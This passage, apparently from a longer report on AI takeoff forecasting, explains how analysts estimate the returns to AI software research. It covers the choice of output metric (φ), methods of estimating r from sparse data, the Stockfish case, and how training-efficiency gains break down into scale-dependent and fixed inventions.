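|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8-fold | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | above 1 |
| Square root of A | 2.8-fold | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | above 0.5 |
| A squared | 64-fold | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | above 2 |

A 1% rise in the square root of A means a rise of about 2% in A, and therefore in research labour. The threshold for acceleration with this metric is 0.5, so an r of 0.75 is enough.

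The threshold r = 1 has its usual meaning only when φ = 1, which requires a metric proportional to the number of effective researchers. For any other metric, a forecaster needs to estimate φ before using r to judge whether progress will accelerate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into his model by treating the level of AI technology as having "no natural units". He assumes that the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing rises as a power η (eta) of that level. Data on growth rates cannot identify η or β separately, because rescaling technology changes both. They can identify the ratio λη/β, in which η replaces φ. This ratio equals the growth rate of research done per unit of computing divided by the growth rate of research effort, so an analyst who can measure the first growth rate does not have to choose a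 unit for technology.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same result in a slightly different form. They multiply the return to research effort by how much capabilities rise with algorithmic efficiency and by how much research effort rises with capabilities. The product of the last two factors does not depend on the scale they choose for capabilities. Their calculation also covers partly automated research, so research effort includes humans and computing as well as AI labour.

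Their r of 1 for training efficiency becomes about 6.5 when output is measured as the exponential of the Epoch index, but the higher value doesn't by itself imply acceleration. Acceleration under that metric requires r to be above 1/φ, so φ would have to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Their rough estimate is 9%, so the product of r and φ is about 0.6 in either unit, below the 1 needed for acceleration.

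The product of r and φ also works for a raw logarithmic index, provided that an analyst recalculates both as the index rises. When the index is at level I, its r is b/I times the r for A, and its φ is I/b times the φ for A, so the product is the same as for A. An analyst who holds φ fixed while r falls would wrongly conclude that the feedback loop is getting weaker.

φ × r predicts whether the growth rate of the research workforce will rise, but whether AI capabilities accelerate can still depend on the scale used to measure them. If A grows at a steady 50% a year, the exponential of a logarithmic index also grows at a steady rate, but the growth rate of the index itself falls. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a term to their condition for accelerating capabilities, to capture any change in how strongly capabilities respond to efficiency. They think this term is close to zero for the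 exponential of the Epoch index. It would be negative for the index itself.

### Three software improvements

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, and a software improvement halves the compute each one needs without making it worse. The same chips can now run 20,000, so φ is 1 and the company can compare r with 1 directly. Lowering φ because some researchers duplicate each other's work would count the duplication twice, since λ already accounts for it.

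Now suppose the improvement halves the cost of training a model, and the company keeps its training budget the same to get a better model. The new model is as good as one its old methods would have produced with twice the computing power. Training efficiency has doubled, but the number of AI researchers may still be 10,000. The value of φ depends on how many of the old researchers it would take to match 10,000 of the new ones.

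| Old researchers needed to match 10,000 new ones | φ for training efficiency | r needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 0.5 | above 2 |
| 20,000 | 1 | above 1 |
| 40,000 | 2 | above 0.5 |

Chan and colleagues assume the middle case when they apply the usual threshold to training efficiency, and call this assumption "potentially questionable". It could understate the gain from a better model. They point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so a better model could be worth far more than a doubling of staff. The assumption could also overstate the gain, especially if the better model is larger and needs more compute to run, since the same chips would then run fewer copies. Later work tries to estimate φ, but without a value for it, an r of 1.5 for training efficiency is compatible with either acceleration or slowdown.

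Finally, suppose the improvement halves the computing power needed to generate realistic video of people dancing, and does nothing for coding, mathematics or experiments. An analyst who measures output by the efficiency of video generation would record a doubling of output. But research labour has not changed, so φ is 0 and the product of φ and r is 0 however high r is.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and "broad" capabilities, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in their condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency. AI could therefore get rapidly better at improving its own algorithms while its usefulness in much of the economy grew slowly, or it could make impressive progress on broad measures that adds little to research.

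Most real metrics mix gains that help research with gains that don't, so φ depends on which gains raised the metric. For example, a metric might be the square root of the product of coding efficiency and video efficiency, while research labour depends only on coding efficiency. Doubling coding efficiency then raises the metric 1.41-fold and doubles research labour, so φ is 2. Doubling video efficiency raises the metric just as much but leaves research labour unchanged, so φ is 0. If the two have always improved at the same rate, φ will be 1 in the historical data. But a company that automates its research might direct its AI systems mainly towards improving coding efficiency, and φ would then be higher than in the historical data.

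## Ways of estimating returns from data

After choosing an output metric, analysts must estimate r from records of output and research effort, and those records are often sparse. *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil and colleagues, compares four methods that differ mainly in how much data they need. It applies them to US productivity, Stockfish and four other kinds of software.

All four methods start from the Jones equation. Added up over the period between two dates, t₁ and t₂, the equation becomes

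A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × (total of E^λ over the period)

The left-hand side is the progress made in the period and the right-hand side is the research done in it, so each period gives one equation. λ, β and θ are unknown, so an analyst needs at least three periods, and therefore output figures for at least four dates. Random variation adds at least one more unknown. For many kinds of software, the analyst has only one average growth rate.

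### Dividing growth rates

The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. It needs only two averages and is exact when both rates are steady, but it can be very inaccurate for a young technology.

Suppose λ and β are both 1 in a new software project, so the true r is 1. The software starts at a level of 1, and the original staff can add 1 unit a year. If the staff grows by 5% a year, the software reaches a level of about 14 after ten years, which is average growth of 26% a year. Dividing that by the 5% staff growth gives an estimated r of 5.3. The estimate is too high because it treats all of the progress as a result of staff growth, when most of it came from the staff the project already had. If the staff had not grown, the estimate would be undefined, because it would require dividing by zero.

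The error shrinks with time. Between years 40 and 50 the same project gives an r of 1.1, because by then cumulative effort is growing almost as slowly as the staff. The error can also have the opposite sign if the technology was already well advanced when the record began. Erdil and colleagues show that the division works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, since the latest effort then outweighs all earlier effort. It can mislead when λ is small.

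Bloom and colleagues used a variant that sets λ to 1 and compares research productivity early and late in the record. Erdil and colleagues find that the resulting estimate of β for the US economy was off by only a few percent. They still advise against the variant, because anyone with enough data to use it could solve the equation above for β directly.

### Regression, and why λ and β are hard to separate

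With more data, an analyst can take logarithms of both sides of the Jones equation:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln E

Each year of data then supplies one growth rate, one level of output and one level of effort, and ordinary linear regression finds the β and λ that fit best. The periods have to be short, because effort should not change much within any of them. Output also has to rise in every period, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues did not use regression on the TFP data.

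A more general problem is that output and effort usually rise together. When both grow exponentially, their opposite effects on the growth rate cancel, and many pairs of λ and β fit equally well. For US productivity, the effects cancel if λ is 1 and β is 3.65, if λ is 0.5 and β is 1.83, or for any other pair where λ/β is 0.27. The data can therefore determine r while barely constraining λ and β individually.

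Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is that if the correlation between ln A and ln E is ρ, the effective number of observations for estimating λ and β separately is the actual number multiplied by 1 − ρ². The US record has about 67 yearly observations and a correlation of 0.974, so the effective number is about three. More years of the same smooth growth would help very little. A period in which research funding suddenly halved would be more useful, because the level of technology would barely change at first and any drop in the pace of progress would help estimate λ.

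Forecasters who need both constants often assume one and calculate the other. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' software estimates, sets λ to 0.4 and gets a β of 0.32. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4 for the whole economy. This ratio of λ to β is nearly the same as the one Bloom and colleagues found with λ set to 1.

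The assumed λ doesn't affect which side of the threshold r falls on, but it does affect how quickly growth accelerates. With *GATE*'s values, and AI systems doing all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of A would raise the growth rate by about 6%. With the same r but λ at 1, the increase would be about 15%.

### Maximum likelihood and US productivity

Maximum likelihood estimation can handle years in which output falls, because it uses a version of the Jones equation in which research produces a predictable amount of progress plus a random amount. A computer then searches for the values of the constants that make the actual record most probable.

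In the simplest version that Erdil and colleagues fit, doing more research is like allowing more time. Doubling research doubles the expected progress but multiplies the typical random deviation by only about 1.4, because some of the good and bad luck cancels out.

This is the best of the four methods if the data are plentiful and the analyst has described the randomness correctly. Under a normal distribution, a sudden leap like Stockfish's in 2020 would be almost impossible, and fitting one to such a record can bias λ and β. Erdil and colleagues found that estimates also change substantially depending on whether the analyst assumes that research done at the same time shares the same luck.

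For US TFP between 1948 and 2014, their best fit has a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, which gives an r of about 0.25. They refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and got standard errors of 0.82 for λ and 2.51 for β, so neither constant is known precisely. In six of the 100 runs λ was negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Without those six, r has a median of 0.25 and a standard error of only 0.06.

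Dropping the six runs assumes that research helps, which is something the data should show. Erdil and colleagues therefore compared their model with one in which λ is 0, meaning research effort has no effect. Their model fitted better, but if research had no effect, an improvement that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. They conclude that the record provides only weak evidence that the measured research input influences TFP, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons.

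This result means that the r of 0.25, like the original estimate of 0.32, depends on an assumption that these data barely support. It does not show that research is useless, because a test with the equivalent of three observations could easily miss a large effect.

### The Stockfish study

Stockfish's development is much better documented. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a network that plays large numbers of games to find out whether a change makes the program stronger. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day and based their measure of output on 255 measurements of Stockfish's playing strength.

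Playing strength comes in Elo points, the usual rating scale in chess. A program also gains Elo if it has longer to think, so the researchers converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced it:

efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain ÷ 143)

With this formula, each gain of 99 Elo points counts as a doubling of efficiency, so a version rated 198 points above an older one would count as four times as efficient.

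| Constant | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Doubling the number of tests therefore speeds up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28% for a given number of tests. The two constants are easier to estimate separately here because testing and efficiency were much less closely correlated than research and productivity were in the US. The estimate of r is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1, so the study does not rule out a value above it.

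The evidence that the input matters is also stronger than in the US case. If testing had no effect, a fit this good would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted two models to the first 80% of the record, one with an effect of testing and one without, and used both to predict the rest. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the model with the effect, which they regard as only a slight advantage. They also could not rule out reverse causation, because people may run more tests when they expect Stockfish to improve.

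Dividing growth rates gives 2.4 instead, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. But with an r of 0.83, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. According to the fitted model, Stockfish was improving faster than that because it was still in an early phase, like the invented project, and much of its progress would have happened even if the amount of testing per year had not grown. Dividing the growth rates credits this progress to the growth in testing, which makes the estimated return almost three times as high.

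### Elo as an output metric

The Elo conversion is itself a choice of output metric. The Jones equation suits a quantity that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. Erdil and colleagues suggest using this criterion to choose between a measure, its logarithm and its exponential. The criterion favours computing time over raw Elo points, but it does not determine how many Elo points a doubling of computing time corresponds to.

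The constant of 143 matches a figure in *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project. A 1% increase in speed adds 1.43 Elo points in games where each player has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and 2.10 points in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. *Useful data* recommends these figures only for speed-ups below about 5%. In another test, Stockfish was given eight times as much thinking time as an identical copy and beat it by 218 points in the longer games, or about 73 points per doubling.

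Changing the constant raises the efficiency measure to a power, so r changes in proportion. If one constant applied to the whole record, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Basis for the conversion | Elo points per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small speed-up, longer games | 99 | 0.83 |
| Small speed-up, shorter games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Eightfold thinking time, longer games | 73 | 1.13 |

The value of 0.56 is less credible than the others unless the ratings also come from short games, where improvements to the program might add more points too. But the value of 1.13 comes from the longer games and a large difference in thinking time, which is arguably a better guide to the total gain over a decade. A reasonable change to the conversion can therefore move r across the threshold.

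Researchers can also measure efficiency without converting Elo, by giving an old version more time until it plays as well as a new one. When the Stockfish project released version 17, it told users that the new version could analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. According to Stockfish's test results, version 14 needs about six times as long to match version 17 in the shorter games, and about 16 times as long in the longer ones. The improvement is scale-dependent, meaning that the efficiency gain grows with the amount of computing used.

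The Elo formula gives much smaller gains for the same two versions. In the longer games, version 17 was 164 points ahead with one set of opening positions and 72 points ahead with another. The formula converts these leads to gains of about 3.1-fold and 1.6-fold, compared with 16-fold in the direct test. Ratings also depend on a program's opponents, and the Stockfish project warns that Elo figures from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

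The direct test does not give a new estimate of r because versions 14 to 17 cover only part of Stockfish's history. But it suggests that the formula missed more than half of the recent doublings in efficiency at longer time limits, and that the estimate of 0.83 is probably too low for these games.

### Estimates from one growth rate

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only how fast efficiency had grown on average. One average gives one equation for three or more unknown constants, so regression and maximum likelihood cannot estimate them. They used Bayesian inference instead. The analyst assigns a probability, called the prior, to every possible set of values for the constants, then raises or lowers it according to how well those values predict the data.

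They measured research effort by counting the different people who had published on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. The output figures came from earlier studies:

- **Computer vision:** the computing power needed to train a model to recognise images.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the number of samples, or pieces of experience, that a program needs to learn a task by trial and error.
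- **SAT solvers:** the running time of programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions.
- **Linear programming:** the running time of programs that find the best plan within limits such as a budget.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
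| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. SAT solvers have the highest r because the number of authors grew by only about 8% a year, compared with about 64% in computer vision (both in log points), not because the solvers improved especially fast.

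The output figure for SAT solvers is also very rough. The underlying study concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for the algorithms. If algorithms had contributed more than hardware, r would be higher still. Progress has also been much faster on some kinds of SAT problem than on others, so a different selection of problems would give a different r.

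Epoch AI's summary of the study points out that the threshold of 1 means different things for different rows. It applies directly only to running efficiency. A program that learns from half as many samples may need just as much compute to run. The figures for SAT solvers and linear programming do measure running time, but these programs do not carry out AI research. None of the four studies estimates φ, defined in the previous section as the effect of the output metric on AI research labour.

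Epoch AI gives more weight to Stockfish than to these four because the Stockfish data are much better. That is a good reason to trust the estimate for chess software, but a weaker reason to think AI research has similar returns. The advantage is also smaller than the standard error of 0.15 implies, since that figure leaves out the uncertainty in the Elo conversion.

### What the priors contribute

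Erdil and colleagues chose vague priors. For both λ and β, the prior has a median of 1 and a 90% range from about 0.08 to 12.7. The resulting prior for r has a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. Its median is also 1, so they initially considered r equally likely to be above or below the threshold.

A single growth rate narrows this range considerably. For computer vision, the top of the 90% range was about 1,400 times the bottom before the update and about three times the bottom afterwards. λ and β remain much less certain. For computer vision, λ could be anywhere from 0.29 to 6.0, and β from 0.22 to 4.1.

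Much of the narrowing depends on another part of the prior. A single average cannot show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, so the researchers had to decide in advance which histories were plausible. They set the prior so that output and effort would typically both grow exponentially, as they do in many fields. Dividing the growth rates gives the right answer under exactly those conditions, so the median for computer vision, 1.44, is unsurprisingly almost identical to the simple ratio of 1.45. The other medians are somewhat further below their ratios, toward the prior's median of 1.

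Stockfish shows how risky this is. If its record had been a single average growth rate, the same Bayesian method would probably have given an r not far below 2.4, because the data would not have shown the early phase. The full record gives 0.83 with the same output metric. A similar error in computer vision would put the true r at about 0.5, which is outside the 90% interval. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out some uncertainty and that they cannot check the model's fit with one data point. They still prefer the Bayesian method to simple division, which has the same weakness and gives no interval.

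The priors matter even more for λ. The median estimates range from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers. A λ of 2.14 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than four times as fast, although duplicated work should push λ below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves's review of earlier studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers.

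In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same Bayesian method to language models and other AI software. They call a λ above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β well, though they hope their ratio, r, is still reasonably accurate. Chan and colleagues used the averages of these later estimates to project a tenfold speed-up in about a year and a half. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same but the speed-up would take roughly twice as long, and a single growth rate provides little basis for choosing between the two pairs of values.

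## Training compute efficiency as the output

Most estimates of r for AI software measure output as training compute efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Analysts usually count compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, so that faster or cheaper chips do not register as software progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, explains the metric through "effective compute", which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. A developer with five times the compute and methods ten times as efficient can train a model that would have needed 50 times the original compute with the old methods.

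### Two ways to measure it

The simpler way to measure training compute efficiency is to fix a performance level and track how the least training compute used to reach it falls over time. Few models score exactly the same, so analysts accept a narrow band of scores, and each trend line may be fitted to only a handful of models. This can produce absurd estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year.

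The other way is to fit a scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from compute, and add a time trend. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and that models released a year later score 5 points higher with the same compute. A year of software progress then raises the score as much as using about 3.2 times the compute, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. This method uses every model in the dataset, but its result depends on the form of the equation.

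A common version of the equation also treats every developer as having equally good software at any date. Anson Ho, who made this assumption in his earlier work, now calls it clearly false. Parker Whitfill showed that it can bias the estimate in either direction, and according to the Epoch AI essay, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's earlier estimate. Since r is proportional to that growth rate for a given research effort, an error of this size would matter more than any of the statistical choices in the previous section.

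### Estimates up to 2023

In an early measurement from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that by 2019 developers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Forethought converts this to a halving of the required compute every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also made rougher estimates over shorter periods, with halving times of four and six months for translation, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota.

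In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Besiroglu and others, estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. An eight-month halving time is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, which later authors usually round to three. Over the whole period, the gain is about 22,000-fold.

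### Newer rates

More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, which let them compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. Their main method gives a sixfold gain in training efficiency each year, and two alternatives give tenfold and twentyfold. Aaron Scher (2025) tracked the models trained with the least compute at each performance level, and his best guess is also twentyfold a year.

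The estimate in Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is closer to the older figures. Cunningham and colleagues list it as 3.5-fold a year for the entire process of building a model, while the Epoch AI essay lists it as threefold and mostly about pretraining. Anson Ho's own best guess for the entire process is tenfold, though he says his answer might change from day to day.

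The last column of the table divides each rate by research effort that triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 1.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.6 |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2.1 |
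| Scher's best guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 2.7 |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals. Anson Ho's range alone is consistent with any r from 0.6 to 3.6. He still thinks software progress of several times a year is likely, because different methods give rates of about that size and individual cases fit them. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about as much compute as GPT-3 in 2020, and the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Comparing the improvement with the usual effect of extra compute gives a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

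### The GPT-2 record

Progress is easier to track against a fixed target, such as the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.85 if research effort tripled annually.

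Another estimate for the same model uses dollar cost. In remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run cost about $43,000. He can now beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests with a three-hour run that costs $73. The cost has therefore fallen 600-fold, which is again about 2.5-fold a year.

Part of this reduction came from cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the price of a given amount of computing fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing Karpathy's 600-fold reduction by 10 leaves a software gain of about 60-fold, or 1.8-fold a year, which lowers r from 0.83 to about 0.53.

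Even the 60-fold gain may include speedups from programs that carry out the same operations in less time, which saves money but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. These speedups seem to have mattered little recently. In public attempts between 2024 and 2026 to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible, they contributed a factor of only about 1.1, and most of the time saved came from needing fewer operations.

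### Taking the 22,000-fold gain apart

The inventions made in AI between 2012 and 2023 do not obviously account for a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual inventions responsible. They started with ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one component of a modern system with its older equivalent and measure how much worse the system becomes.

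Their modern system was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Two changes had the largest effect, each reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. One was rescaling signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it, and the other was using AdamW, a modern method for adjusting the parameters, instead of a simpler method. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula that sets each unit's output, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made a difference of less than 5% in the compute needed.

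These factors cannot be multiplied together. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components at once to recreate something like the original 2017 Transformer, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the individual results predicts a 3.43-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each invention contributed.

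They then trained networks of many sizes to see whether some inventions help more as compute grows. For each type of network, they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = K · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and K is a constant. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the 2017 version, so the inventions in between barely changed it. For the LSTM, the standard network for language before the Transformer, it was only 0.067.

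To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, so it grows in proportion to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

A second invention, a better balance between model size and training text, also helps more at larger scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase the amount of training text much faster than that advice implied. At large scales, the efficiency lost by following the older advice grows with compute.

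Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a leading model in 2023 on the trend they used. They first estimated a total gain of 6,930-fold and later revised it to about 3,360-fold.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the 2023 budget | Grows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
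| All other inventions counted | 2.6-fold | No |

Without the scale-dependent improvements, only the 2.6-fold gain remains, or about 9% a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for the total. Small models have benefited much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### Why rising compute looks like invention

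Suppose researchers invent a method whose advantage over the old one is the square root of the compute used, and then invent nothing else for three years.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if compute goes 100, 400, 1,600, 6,400 | 10-fold | 20-fold | 40-fold | 80-fold |
| Gain if compute stays at 100 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |

In the first row, an analyst who compares each year's best model with the old method would see efficiency double every year, but all of the growth after year 0 comes from larger budgets. If the budgets stop growing, as in the second row, efficiency stops growing too. An analyst who mistook the doubling for steady software progress and divided the growth in efficiency by the growth of research effort would get a positive r.

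The result also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Over the same period, the efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 0.44 with the LSTM baseline and 0 with the Transformer baseline.

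### Doubts about the explanation

The 3,360-fold total assumes that the LSTM trend holds for another five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. When the researchers made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The value of r varies proportionally less because it depends on the logarithm of the gain. The low figure would make r about 24% smaller and the high one about 29% larger.

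Nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as large Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap between them. As a precedent, Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long thought a simpler optimizer was much worse than AdamW for Transformers, until a later study nearly closed that gap by choosing better settings.

Better training data is the main rival explanation. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Anson Ho doubts that changes in network design could account for a gain that large, and cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress came from data. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate synthetic text aimed at the skills they want, and spend billions of dollars on data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments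 on data. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who made the comparison claim a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

Data can also make the metric misleading. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its larger teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the compute. Analysts who count only the small model's training record a gain of more than thirtyfold, but they leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation of this kind reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without letting a developer with the same budget reach new ones.

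Anson Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependent improvements both matter. He notes that capabilities rose in the year before his essay even though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent improvements do. The role of data matters for takeoff forecasts because AI systems might be able to keep improving data on fixed hardware.

Researchers may also have found scale-dependent improvements because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the evidence rules out the usual model, in which software gains are the same at every scale. But they suggest that developers who expected their budgets to keep growing had a reason to work on methods that help more at larger scales. With a fixed budget, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work at their current scale. The historical record cannot show how productive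 that search would be.

However, Forethought argues that while hardware was growing, each new scale gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, and that this would stop if hardware were fixed. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale also tend to need the most compute to discover and test. Both arguments suggest that r on fixed hardware is lower than the historical estimates.

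### Returns built on this metric

Forethought's range of 1 to 4 for r starts from training efficiency. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision as their main evidence, and mentioned preliminary work at Epoch AI suggesting that r is at least as high for language models. They then allowed r to be up to twice as high, because better training combines with later improvements such as fine-tuning, scaffolding and faster running. They thought new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Both adjustments are judgements, and together they make a larger difference to r than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold.

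Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as the research input. Their central estimates are about 1.26 for computer vision, about 1.89 for language models, and above 1 for reinforcement learning. The 90% interval for language models also lies above 1. The intervals for the three fields are wide and overlap heavily, so the estimates do not show that returns differ between the fields. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's staff and computing, is about 1.

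If the count of papers stays the same, the estimate for language models changes roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the yearly gain.

| Measure of language model progress | Yearly gain | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 4 |
| 2024 estimate for 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 1.3 |
| The same inventions at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3-fold | 0.5 |
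| Scale-independent inventions only | 1.09-fold | 0.2 |

An r of 4 is probably too high, because the tenfold rate may apply only to recent years, when research effort was also growing faster. The estimate of 0.2 is too low for a forecast about fixed hardware, because it leaves out gains like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A laboratory with a 2023-sized budget that still used LSTMs would become hundreds of times more efficient by switching, without any new chips.

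The values of 1.3 and 0.5 describe the same inventions by the same researchers and differ only in the amount of compute at which the gain is measured. The higher value seems more relevant to a company that automates its research with a large stock of hardware. But using it requires assuming that researchers who had that much compute from the beginning would have made the same discoveries at the same pace. Even a reliable value could be compared with the threshold of 1 only if φ is 1 for training efficiency.

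Computer vision shows how much depends on the choice between two published measurements of the same metric. Davidson gives an example in which training efficiency for image recognition doubles every nine months and r is 3. Research effort must then double every 27 months, since

r = doubling time of effort ÷ doubling time of output = 27 ÷ 9 = 3

Replacing the nine months with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lowers r from 3 to about 1.7 (27 ÷ 16). Both values are above the threshold, but the starting value of 3 is high. Erdil and colleagues found that the number of computer vision researchers doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by nine gives the r of about 1.4 that Forethought relies on, whereas dividing by 16 gives 0.8.

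Neither doubling time is obviously wrong. They cover different periods, and Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed at the level of a 2012 network, which later networks could match with very little compute. If some improvements in vision were scale-dependent, as they were in language, measuring progress at this low level would have captured only part of their benefit.

### What training efficiency leaves out

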